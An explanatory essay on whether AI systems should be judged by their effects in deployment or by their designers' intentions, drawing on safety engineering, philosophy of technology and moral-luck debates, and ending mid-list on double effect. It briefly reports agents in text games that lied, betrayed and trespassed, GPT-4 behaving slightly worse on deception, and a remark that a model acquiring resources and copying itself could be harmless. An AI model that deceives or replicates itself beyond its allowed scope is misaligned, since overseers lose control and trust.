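# Judging AI systems by their effects in use rather than by their designers' intentions

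## The principle, its terms and the argument for it

On one view of AI safety, whether an AI system is safe depends on how people implement and use it, whatever its makers meant it to do. The view comes from safety engineering, where engineers assess aircraft, missiles and medical machines in the settings where they are used. It now figures in debates about how regulators should approve AI products, what companies should test before release, and who should pay when something goes wrong. People often state it as a single principle, but it contains several claims that need separate defences.

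In an invented example, a software company builds a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours on a hospital's website, and it does so accurately. Patients begin to consult it at night. A man with chest pain asks whether the heart clinic is open. The chatbot correctly replies that it opens at eight in the morning, and he goes back to bed. A woman whose child has a fever learns from the chatbot that the emergency room is open all night, and drives there. Nobody at the company or the hospital meant the chatbot to help people decide whether to go to the emergency room, but patients use it for that.

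The *model* here is the trained program that turns a patient's question into a reply, apart from any product. The *AI system* is the model together with the chat window, the table of opening hours, the company's instructions and the filters on its answers. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, make much the same distinction after comparing definitions from academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction can matter in court, as in China's AlienChat case, which they discuss. The court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material, and held them at fault rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the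 output.

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to use among real people and institutions. The company is the *provider*, which builds or markets the system, and the hospital is the *deployer*, which uses it in its own services. The *designer's intention* is what the people who made the chatbot wanted it to do, whether or not they said so. *Intended use* is a legal term, central to medical device rules, for the use that the law attributes to a provider, mainly from its claims, instructions and design. Intended use can differ from the designer's intention. For example, the company's engineers might privately hope that patients will ask the chatbot about symptoms, while the company advertises it only for questions about opening hours.

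The *deployed effect* of a system is the difference between what happens when it is used and what would have happened without it. Suppose that 1,000 patients consult the chatbot at night over a year and 40 of them need emergency care. Thirty of the 40 go to the hospital and ten stay at home. Before the chatbot, patients rang a switchboard, and 36 out of 40 callers who needed emergency care went to the hospital, while four stayed at home. The deployed effect is therefore six more people at home who should be in hospital, which can't be calculated from the chatbot's records without the earlier figures for the switchboard.

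### Three claims that the principle runs together

The claim that effects matter more than intentions may be about safety, worth or responsibility. As a claim about safety, it means that safety is a property of a system in use, so nobody can say how safe a chatbot is without knowing who consults it, at what hour, and what other help they have. As a claim about worth, it means that unplanned benefits make a system better, for example when a chatbot spares 200 people a needless journey. As a claim about responsibility, it means that those who cause harm should answer for it whatever they intended.

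One can consistently accept the claim about safety and reject the one about responsibility. Suppose the hospital moves the chat window from its visitors' page to the top of its emergency page without telling the company. The chatbot becomes more dangerous that day, and somebody ought to move it back or change it. But the company has done nothing new, had no way of knowing about the move, and had warned the hospital in writing against medical use. Holding the company responsible for what happened to the six patients would require a further argument about fault, foresight, or who can best bear the loss. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, separate the two questions on similar grounds. They argue that proposals for accountability may help to reduce harm but aim mainly at justice for the people whom AI systems have harmed.

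A system's safety is also different from its overall worth. The injuries to the six patients count against the chatbot's safety even if the other 200 save themselves a trip. Counting injuries is not enough to decide whether the benefit to the 200 outweighs the harm to the six, because that is a judgment about trade-offs.

### The argument for judging safety by effects

The claim about safety rests on an argument with four premises:

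1. What happens in use is what harms people.
2. Designers' intentions predict those harms poorly.
3. Observers can detect a system's effects and trace them to the system.
4. They can do so in time to act.

So people should judge a system's safety by its effects. Each premise needs testing, and the sections that follow test them.

If harm arises in use and intentions predict it poorly, that is a reason to stop relying on intentions, but not yet a reason to rely on effects. To rely on effects, investigators must be able to tell the six patients who stayed at home because of the chatbot from the four who would have done so anyway, and they must do it before the chatbot keeps many more at home. Where they cannot, the hospital needs evidence other than intentions or observed effects, such as how the system behaves in tests before release.

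Even the premise that harm happens in use, the safest-looking of the four, needs a qualification. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include among the harms of AI some that occur while developers are still training a model, such as damage to the environment and harm to the workers who process the data, and a study of the chatbot's patients would not find these.

### Where the idea comes from

Aerospace engineers created the field of system safety in the 1950s for US intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor and a leading figure in the field, defines safety in *Safety-III* (2026) as freedom from unacceptable losses, where the people with a stake in the system say which losses are unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Singhal (2026)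 discusses in *The Conscience Fallacy*, similarly counts something as safe when it poses no intolerable risk, and a risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how serious it would be.

"System" here is broader than in "AI system" and includes the operators, managers, procedures and surroundings. Engineers in this tradition call safety *emergent*, meaning that it arises from how these parts interact, so inspecting them one by one will miss it. Leveson gives the example of a person firing a gun. Doing so in an empty desert, with the gun pointed away from themselves, is reliable and safe, while firing the same gun in a crowded mall is just as reliable but unsafe.

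Leveson applies this to software in a column for Communications of the ACM. Software cannot burn or explode on its own and can do physical harm only through the equipment it controls. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe there, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. The makers of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine of the 1980s, similarly drew on software from earlier models. As Leveson recounts in *Safeware*, they decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks, which left more of the protection to the software. Several patients died or suffered injuries.

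Like these cases, Leveson's column bears on the premise that intentions predict harm poorly, but its finding is more general. Over about 40 years, she has examined hundreds of accidents involving software and found none in which programmers had made an error in implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The fault lay in the requirements. Requirements are roughly a written version of what designers intend, so a system can do everything its designers asked and still cause an accident. However, because she examined only accidents, her finding cannot show how often sound intentions lead to safe products.

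*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment describe a component, and that good scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish that the deployed system is safe. It cites Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots were not told about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

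System safety engineers look for hazards and try to design them out before anyone gets hurt. Leveson criticizes people who infer safety from a clean record. When no losses occur, she writes in *Safety-III*, people believe that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed, and their overconfidence may increase the real risk. A hospital whose chatbot has gone a year without a death therefore has less evidence of safety than it might think. The hazard already existed on the first night that the chatbot showed clinic hours to a man with chest pain. The engineering tradition strongly supports the claim that safety is a property of the whole system in use, but it supports judging by effects only if "effects" includes those that could occur and have not.

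### Broader definitions of AI safety

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines safety in forward-looking terms, as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". "Use" includes the other software, equipment, physical surroundings, people and politics around an algorithm, even a hospital's temptation to cover staff shortages with technology. Habli regards what is "unacceptable", to whom and given what alternatives, as a social question for the affected people or their representatives. The definition can cover harm whether or not anyone intended it. Intention plays a smaller part, distinguishing kinds of harmful event: unintended harm is an accident or incident, malicious harm is a security event, and a surgeon's incision is harm that someone intends and can justify.

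Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that a project belongs to the field of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this definition with two narrower ones, which limit the field either to catastrophic risks from future systems or to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that either limit would push useful work aside for reasons unrelated to how much harm it prevents. The first would push aside work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and the second would push aside theoretical work on whether artificial agents would seek power. Sorting by aim is reasonable for a field of research but would be a poor test of a product, because a team that aims to reduce harm may still build a dangerous chatbot.

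A definition doesn't specify what a given product has to achieve. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, uses the example of a metal rod. Engineers can rate the rod for a certain load over a certain time and within a range of temperatures, and it then passes or fails for a particular application. Language models mostly lack such a specification, so testers who probe them for known faults have no agreed line between pass and fail. Without a standard, a buyer has no grounds for trusting the rod, even though, as one reader pointed out, it is exactly as strong either way. This is one reason to consider intended use even when judging by effects, since testers can use a statement of it to decide which effects to look for.

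### Is safety ever a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their leading example is the phishing email, which lures its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model that drafts it has no access to the malicious content behind the link. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. The same problem arises with other requests. Whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, which a malicious user can hide, so the model lacks the information to decide correctly. A propagandist, for example, can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards. Defences against misuse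 therefore belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the thesis mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for bias, accidents and attacks that trick a model through its inputs. They also accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed models for legal or medical advice. Their exceptions include outputs that are bad however they are used, namely AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children and memorised copyrighted text. They had also listed sexual images of people who have not consented, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They still thought that refusing all nudity could be worthwhile, because users would lose much less than if a model refused to write any emails. A developer may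 therefore have good reason to build a safeguard into the model even where the harm depends wholly on context.

They also want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is close to estimating the deployed effect in advance. Any such estimate goes out of date as models and defences improve. They think developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, but they call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" and see no legal tool that would enforce this. So they hold the claim about safety without a settled view of who should answer for harm.

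O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model level, and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful. This seems like good advice, and it is compatible with the systems view, because the best place to fix a problem may not be where it can be measured. The company might retrain its model to answer any mention of chest pain with the emergency number, but it would still have to find out whether patients then called the number.

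Dangerous capabilities raise a harder objection, because if a model can help a novice produce a biological weapon, it seems not to matter which product contains it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the study of such capabilities "upstream" safety and the assessment of a product in its context "downstream" safety. In the paper's example, the same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, while in a factory the main control may be a way to disable it before maintenance. The paper compares dangerous capabilities to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. A single capability may likewise contribute to many different harms. Yet the paper adds that, on the downstream view, even a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself could be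 harmless or beneficial in some applications.

The disagreement shrinks if risk is written as a function R(m, c), where m is the model and c is the setting. For a model that drafts emails, R is low in most offices and high when a fraudster uses it. For a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, R may be intolerable in nearly every setting where the public can reach it, since a few of those users will be malicious and the harm is vast. One can then call the model itself dangerous without naming a setting, but the claim is still about the model's risk across a great many settings.

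This makes it easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One realistic route to catastrophe is enough to show that a capability is dangerous, whereas a finding of safety has to cover every realistic setting. Car makers have a procedure for analysing a component independently of its use, but McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose model has far more uses. Developers can sometimes argue that a model is too weak to cause a particular catastrophe in any setting. If sound, the argument holds for the model itself, but only for the catastrophes it covers. Even if the hospital's model were far too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the man with chest pain would still have gone back to bed. Singhal, who thinks that developers' safety frameworks secure the model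 and leave the system unexamined, grants that cutting off a model's access to dangerous tools can lower the risk in the world. Doing so does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Sometimes the model does not need to be safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*, argue that engineers can often document the safety of an AI-enabled system without proving anything about the AI itself, provided that the rest of the system keeps the AI's errors from doing harm.

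## Whether purpose and value lie in a system's design or in its use

The company built the hospital's chatbot to give opening hours, but patients used it to decide whether to go to the emergency room. Most people would still say its purpose was to give opening hours and the other use was a side effect. That contradicts a well-known slogan in systems thinking, "the purpose of a system is what it does." Philosophers of technology similarly disagree about whether a product can be good or bad by design, or only through what people do with it. If purpose and value lay wholly in use, people could assess an AI system without asking what its designers wanted.

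### Purpose as behaviour

The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", now often shortened to POSIWID, comes from Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and in many later talks. In a 2001 lecture in Spain, he called it a "basic dictum" and a better place to start than good intentions, expectations or moral judgments. He also said there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

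A consultant has practical reasons to say that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Clients set up a system for a stated purpose, and when it doesn't achieve that purpose, they resist changes by restating it. The slogan takes away that defence. A reader named Rob offered this explanation in a 2025 debate about the slogan, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* reprints it.

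Beer illustrated the slogan with examples from his own life. When his car needed spare parts, the manufacturer moved them between repair shops so slowly that other parts failed before his garage could finish the job. The company may have wanted to limit the capital tied up in stock, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He also lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to take a small diesel train full of noisy tourists, with no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that observers impute purposes to systems. That idea weakens the slogan more than most people who repeat it seem to notice. If purpose depends on the observer, the manufacturer and Beer can both be right about the spare parts,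 and watching the system more closely will not settle which purpose is the real one.

Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, reached a similar view in *Thinking in Systems*, a popular introduction to systems thinking. She defines a system as having elements, interconnections, and a function or purpose, which is the hardest of the three to see. She says the best way to find the purpose is to watch the system for a while. If a frog turns right and catches a fly, then turns left and catches another, its purpose has to do with catching flies, not with turning. If a government says it wants to protect the environment but puts little money or effort into doing so, environmental protection is not its purpose. "Purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals," she writes. A system's purpose also doesn't have to be one that any person holds. Farmers, dealers, bankers,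 police and people in psychological pain each pursue their own ends, and together they produce a level of drug addiction that none of them wants.

Meadows's examples, however, rely on more than results. A frog that lunges at a fly and misses has still shown that it is trying to catch it. Meadows judges the government's purpose by its budget, so if it had spent heavily and the rivers had stayed dirty, she would presumably still say it was trying to clean them. Behaviour in this broad sense includes attempts, corrections and spending. Beer's negative version does not allow for a sincere attempt that keeps failing.

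### A rule of method or a claim about motives

In a note on the 2025 debate, the software engineer Nelson Elhage separated two meanings of the slogan. The first is a rule of method, that to understand a complex system one should study how it and its parts actually behave, and set aside how anyone intends or believes them to behave. For example, an engineer tracing a fault needs to know whether the software logs an incoming message, not whether it is supposed to. The second is a claim about motives, that when a system persistently does harm, one should consider whether its designers or operators want the harm, whatever they say. Elhage regards the rule of method as close to a truism, but useful. He thinks the inference to motives has some value too, but only as a heuristic to weigh against the details of the case.

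People easily confuse what a system was designed to do with what it does in use. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outcomes are exactly what it was designed to produce, because "the machine is never broken". This assumption is harmless as a way to make an investigator look at outcomes, but as a conclusion it would rule out the accidents that Leveson traced to faulty requirements, since nobody designed those machines to crash.

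### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" in April 2025 on his site Astral Codex Ten. If the slogan were true, he argued, a cancer hospital's purpose would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Both statements are obviously false. The hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The buses are there to carry people, and the emissions are a side effect.

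The hospital partly fails at its purpose, and someone who equates purpose with results has no way to describe that. Alexander suggests that people who like the slogan try saying "No system has ever failed at its purpose" instead, and see whether they still believe it. The bus system achieves its purpose but also emits carbon dioxide. Here Alexander is at odds with the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Meadows quotes with approval. Hardin thought "side-effects" roughly meant effects that the speaker had not foreseen or did not want to think about, and that they deserved the word "side" no more than the principal effect did. His advice is sound for anyone listing harms, since the emissions warm the planet whatever people call them, but it doesn't follow that the city runs buses in order to emit carbon dioxide.

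Alexander also searched social media for uses of the slogan. Most people praised it without applying it to anything. Those who did apply it nearly always picked the effect they liked least and called it the system's only real purpose. This is a criticism of the slogan's users, and a few posts on X are weak evidence, but they illustrate a problem with the slogan itself. A system does many things, and the slogan gives no rule for deciding which of them is its purpose.

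In his follow-up post he added an argument from prediction, which is the strongest objection to the slogan taken literally. Suppose that the cancer hospital is on course to cure 70 percent of its patients next year. Anyone who believed that its purpose was to cure two-thirds should expect the managers to welcome a plan for bringing the rate back down. But the managers would fire whoever proposed it, and they would adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, as the ordinary account of their purpose predicts. Knowing a system's purpose therefore helps to predict what people will do when their options change, beyond what a record of results under past conditions shows.

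### Incentives, acceptance and rewards

Aashish Reddy replied in a post, *Come On Scott Alexander*. He concedes the examples of the hospital and the army, where bad outcomes arise because the world is difficult. He argues that the slogan works better where bad outcomes come from an institution's incentives and a different structure could produce better ones. His example is a civil service whose leaders talk of rapid innovation while its incentives favour caution and slowness. Alexander answered that one can describe this by saying that the goal is rapid change and the effect is to prevent it. Reddy responded that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. An institution's founders, present leaders and staff may all want different things, and an average of their goals might not be a goal that anybody holds. People understand that a bird's wings are for flying even though nobody designed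 them.

Reddy is right that institutions often have no single author whose intention could settle the matter. But his test is whether a differently structured civil service would do better, and finding that out requires a comparison, as it did for the chatbot's deployed effect, rather than just watching the existing service. Alexander makes a related point about a city's affordable housing office, which may make homes slightly cheaper than they would be without it even while prices rise for other reasons. An observer who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that the office was making homes more expensive.

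Another reply is that anyone who keeps running a system whose results they know accepts those results. Rob, the reader who explained the dictum through consulting, illustrated this with a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, he gets another from the shelter, until someone remarks that he is feeding shelter cats to coyotes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants that this reply makes sense against people who refuse all change because a system began with good intentions, but he doubts that many people argue that way. Accepting a result is also different from aiming at it. A commenter on *The purpose of a system is what it rewards*, a July 2025 LessWrong post, observed that harmful systems often persist because of inertia, lack of imagination and confusion about who should act.

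The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a way to tell a system's intended effects from its side effects. She drew on the Catholic principle of double effect, which can permit an act with a bad effect if, among other conditions, the agent does not intend that effect. Her test is whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. The cancer hospital would, but she thought that NEPA, the American law requiring environmental reviews of federal projects, would not. Alexander found the test interesting but asked whose willingness to switch counts. A charity's board, donors and junior staff might gladly help the poor just as much without paying the chief executive, while the chief executive would object.

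The LessWrong post looks for a system's purpose in what it rewards people for doing. Its author, a former Meta employee, reports that the company judged staff on getting people to spend more time on their screens and click on advertisements, despite its mission statement about human connection. The author found that Google mainly rewarded its Search staff for making search useful. Rewards are a fallible guide to purpose, because an organisation may reward something easy to measure as a step towards something else, and a car has a purpose without rewarding anyone. But an outsider with access to the criteria for bonuses and promotions can read them before any harm has occurred.

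The rule of method still holds. Mission statements are poor evidence of what a system does, and an investigator should look at all its effects. The claim about motives holds only in a weaker form. When operators know about a harm, have a workable alternative and still change nothing, their inaction is evidence that they accept the harm, and perhaps that they want it. But a system's purpose is not the same as its effects. A hospital that reads the figures on its chatbot and leaves the chat window where it is has accepted that some patients will stay at home when they should not. It has not made keeping them there the chatbot's purpose, and saying that the chatbot has failed them still requires the ordinary sense of "purpose".

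### The case for value-neutral technology

The question of purpose is what a system is for, and the question of value is whether its design can itself be good or bad. According to the *value-neutrality thesis*, a design cannot be good or bad in itself, because values belong to the people who make and use technology. This view is common in conversation, but philosophers seldom defend it explicitly. Heyndels (2023) identifies one clear exception, Pitt's (2014) *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*.

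*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) explains that, for Pitt, a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and it motivates action. A bridge endorses nothing and has no motives. The standard counterexample is a set of low bridges that Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, supposedly built to keep Black people out. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt thinks that even if it is true, it shows only the architect's values. He adds that an artefact contains only matter, so nobody can perceive a value in it.

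That last argument takes the thesis too literally, as Swoboda and Lauwaert point out. Almost everyone who says that a design carries a value means that the design by itself gives good reason to expect its use to promote or damage that value, not that an inspector could find the value inside it. On this reading, a low bridge is not neutral if buses cannot pass under it and poorer people travel by bus, and one can establish both facts without asking the architect. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) also reject Pitt's defence of neutrality, though they call it the best one. They favour a school of design that takes moral values into account when people build and analyse artefacts.

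### Intended, embodied and realised value

If designs can carry values, it remains to say which ones. Van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, gave an influential answer. An artefact *x* embodies a value *V* if two conditions hold and are connected:

1. Designers designed *x* for *V*.
2. The use of *x* is conducive to *V*.

On this account, a technology embodies a value only if its designers designed it for that value and it is conducive to the value because of that design. A sea dyke embodies safety because engineers design it to protect people from flooding, and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being because it fails to deliver the well-being its makers intended for the patient.

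Van de Poel later extended the account to AI and distinguished three kinds of value. *Intended value* is what the designers aim at. *Embodied value* is intended value that the artefact would achieve if used properly. *Realised value* is what comes about in actual use. The pacemaker has an intended value that it does not embody. A sound dyke whose operators leave its gates open during a storm embodies safety without realising it. These failures need different remedies, because the dyke's operators should run it differently, whereas somebody has to redesign the pacemaker. If a good design used properly has harmful consequences that nobody foresaw, the designers may have to add a value to their original list.

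Van de Poel gives two reasons for not judging a system by its realised value. People learn this value only once the system is in operation, but they want to assess the system earlier. The realised value may also have little to do with the system itself. If a self-driving car kills several people in one accident, that doesn't prove that the car is unsafe, because misuse or exceptional circumstances may have caused the accident.

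His second argument is stronger against judging by a single outcome than against judging by a pattern. If the same kind of car keeps having the same kind of accident under ordinary conditions, bad luck is a poor explanation, although it takes a great many miles to find a pattern in rare accidents. The argument from timing is harder to answer, but it also applies in part to embodied value. Whether a dyke is conducive to safety depends on how it performs in storms, which engineers can predict well because they understand water and earth. They understand far less about what a general-purpose language model will do among patients at two in the morning, so the second condition may be nearly as hard to check before release as the realised value.

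### Affordances

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to making the designers' intention a condition, partly because people cannot observe intentions. If one embankment is built against floods and an identical one is built to carry a road, both hold back the sea equally well, but only the first embodies safety on the definition above. Nobody could tell which one does by examining them, and if the builders are long dead and left no records, nobody may ever find out. Klenk also objects that a value fixed by the original design could not change as people found new uses for the artefact.

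Defenders of the intention condition have an answer to each objection. Manuals, advertising and design documents provide evidence of intentions, and medical device law routinely relies on such evidence. To explain how an artefact's value can change, van de Poel treats the artefact as a physical structure together with a *use plan*, which describes how to use it for some goal. A user who privately departs from the plan is only improvising, but one who works out a new plan and passes it on to others has in effect redesigned the artefact, which may then embody a new value even though it is physically unchanged. If nurses began teaching patients to use the chatbot as a night-time guide to care, they would be its designers too. This saves the account, but only by allowing use to help determine which values an artefact embodies.

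Klenk's alternative rests on *affordances*, a notion from ecological psychology. An affordance is an action that an artefact makes easier or more likely for a given user in a given setting. A chair affords sitting because of its shape and stability and because of human bodies and customs, so the affordance lies in the relation between the chair and its users. On this account, an artefact embodies a value when people have reason to value, or to deplore, what it affords. The designers' wishes do not matter, so the road embankment is as safe as its twin.

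Van de Poel objects that without the intention condition artefacts would embody far too many values, because nearly everything can be misused. The bread knife, for example, plainly affords stabbing. A natural response is to grade affordances by how much they raise the chance of an action. In most kitchens a bread knife barely raises the chance that anybody gets stabbed, while in a prison it may raise it a good deal. The knife's value then varies with the setting, much as the risk *R(m, c)* of a model varied with its context in the previous section. This will not satisfy anyone who wants a single verdict on the knife, but it fits how prison governors and cooks actually treat knives. A separate moral judgment is still needed to decide whether the action an artefact makes likelier is good.

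### Whether AI systems can embody values

Pitt's argument depends on the fact that bridges do not make decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that some AI systems do. They focus on artificial agents, which pursue goals without step-by-step human direction. Such an agent ranks the available options and picks the highest, and Pitt says values are for ranking options. On Swoboda and Lauwaert's view, an agent embodies a moral value if it contains a model of morality that reliably steers its choices. Acting in line with a value is not enough. A cash machine displays a customer's balance honestly, but it has no representation of honesty.

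In 2023, Pan and colleagues published experiments using 134 text-based adventure games in which players often profit from lying, stealing or killing. Some agents had learned to play by trial and error, collecting points for achievements. The researchers gave one of these an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each possible action for immorality and made bad actions less attractive. It behaved better than the same kind of agent without a conscience in ten of 13 categories of wrongdoing, but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with a written instruction to behave morally. The instruction improved its behaviour in every category except deception, where it did marginally worse. It behaved best when they also told it not to care about achievements.

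Because the comparison is like with like, it is reasonable to credit the additions with the improvement, at least in these games and for models that are now several generations old. Whether the result refutes Pitt depends on what he counts as an endorsement. The agents have values if a value is anything that ranks options and steers choice, but a numerical score is not an endorsement if endorsing something takes a mind that cares about it. Swoboda and Lauwaert use the less demanding notion and do not claim that the agents have consciousness or desires. That notion seems to be enough for judging safety, which depends on whether the design makes good conduct likely.

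The GPT-4 result also bears on where a value is embodied. The instruction was part of the AI system, not of the model, and a deployer could delete it in a few seconds. A value in the trained model would be harder to remove by accident, but also harder to inspect. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between ways of building values in. Explicit rules need an exhaustive list of conditions and a fixed order of priority for when values conflict. Utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes, handle trade-offs more easily, but values are hard to quantify. Van de Poel adds a complication specific to systems that keep learning after release. They may adapt in ways that make them no longer conducive to a value they once embodied, which he calls *disembodying* it. An assessment of such a system can therefore go out of date even if nobody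 changes the design.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, looks instead at the affordances of these systems. The one he identifies is "experience-as-real", meaning that they prompt people to experience their outputs as if an agent with intentions or understanding had produced them. He opens with a woman in a café confiding in a chatbot as she would in a patient old friend. Even if she doesn't believe it is conscious, its coherent, responsive language is enough to trigger the habits she uses with people, and conversational interfaces and apparent memory strengthen the effect. This may help to explain the case of the man with chest pain. A printed sign with the clinic's hours would have given him the same information, but he had asked a question and received what felt like an answer. Klenk leaves open whether the affordance is valuable on balance, since it can both comfort and mislead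 people.

### An engagement feed that nobody meant to be harmful

An invented case shows how far these accounts diverge. A company runs a feed of posts for neighbourhoods. A model predicts how likely each user is to like or comment on a post, and the software ranks posts by a score:

score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment)

Staff weight comments five times as heavily as likes because they take comments as a sign of real interest. A post about the library's new hours has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.15. A post accusing a neighbour of poisoning dogs has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 6 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.34 and users see it first. Over the following months they see more accusations, some of them false, and quarrel more. Nobody at the company wanted this, but staff did want people to use the feed, and their bonuses depend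 on how long people spend on it.

| View | Verdict on the quarrels | What an assessor must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of method | An effect to study, whatever the purpose | How users behave with and without the feed |
| Claim about motives | Perhaps what the company secretly wants | Whether the quarrels persist, and what staff know |
| Purpose as somebody's goal | A side effect of holding attention | What staff are trying to do |
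| Purpose as a product of structure | Part of the purpose, if another ranking would avoid them | What other rankings would produce |
| Purpose as reward | Not the purpose, which is time spent | How the company sets bonuses |
| Value neutrality | The fault of people, not of the feed | Who chose what, and why |
| Embodied value | Not a value in the feed, which merely fails to embody respect | What designers aimed at, and what proper use produces |
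| Affordance | A harmful value in the feed | How strongly the feed encourages quarrelling among these users |

The claim about motives is weakest here, because the example stipulates that nobody wanted the quarrels. Investigators of a real case couldn't assume that, and they would have some reason to suspect a company whose bonuses reward time spent. But the bonuses wouldn't show whether staff welcomed the quarrels or had never noticed them.

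The weight of five on comments is a problem for value neutrality. If the company changes it to one, the library's post scores 0.11 and the accusation 0.10, so their order reverses even though the users, their tempers and the posts stay the same. Anyone who knew the formula and the predictions could have foreseen which post would come first, and the non-literal reading of a value-laden design requires only that. This holds even though, as a defender of neutrality can rightly say, the staff chose the weight and the neighbours wrote the accusations.

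Van de Poel discusses a case much like this one, a recommender system that unintentionally and systematically creates echo chambers. He admits that it may seem mistaken to say that such a system does not embody a disvalue. He answers that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers acquire an obligation to design against it, and not intending it is no longer enough. Until they design against it, the system fails to embody a positive value. In practice, both van de Poel and Klenk would have the company change the ranking once the pattern is clear. But on van de Poel's account the feed has no harmful value to detect before then, while on Klenk's it has had one since launch, and a tester who showed the feed to a few hundred users might have found it.

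Suppose the company learns of the quarrels and an engineer offers a ranking that would halve them. If the new ranking would hold users' attention equally well and cost nothing, and the managers still refuse it, Sargeant's test suggests that they want the quarrels for some reason. If it would cut the time people spend on the feed by 2 percent, a refusal shows only that the managers are unwilling to lose that time to halve the quarrels. The neighbours quarrel just as much in either case, so a study of the feed's effects could not distinguish the two. Someone deciding whether to trust the managers' next product would want to know why they refused.

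## Blame for harm that nobody intended

When the man with chest pain went back to bed, the result was bad whether or not anyone was at fault. Whether the company acted wrongly by selling the chatbot and whether its engineers are careless people are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised January 2025) distinguishes judgments of states of affairs as good or bad, of actions as right or wrong, and of people's characters, and treats judgments of responsibility, praise and blame as a further kind. These judgments often differ. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The outcome is good and the tyrant does what morality demands, but he deserves little credit for it.

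### Identical systems, opposite intentions

Suppose two laboratories release the same AI system, which advises people about their medicines, in two similar towns. Over a year, in each town, it saves 100 people from dangerous drug combinations and leads two others to take a fatal overdose. Both laboratories expected roughly these figures. One laboratory wants to save lives and regrets the deaths. The other has bet that a drug maker's shares will fall, so it wants people to die from that company's drug and doesn't care about the 100 people saved.

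The outcomes are equal, and the system is equally safe in both towns. A resident deciding whether to follow its advice would learn nothing more about last year's risks by reading the laboratories' emails. Yet most people would feel that the malicious laboratory had done something worse.

The doctrine of double effect, which Sargeant's test for side effects drew on, offers an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In a standard modern version, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

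1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

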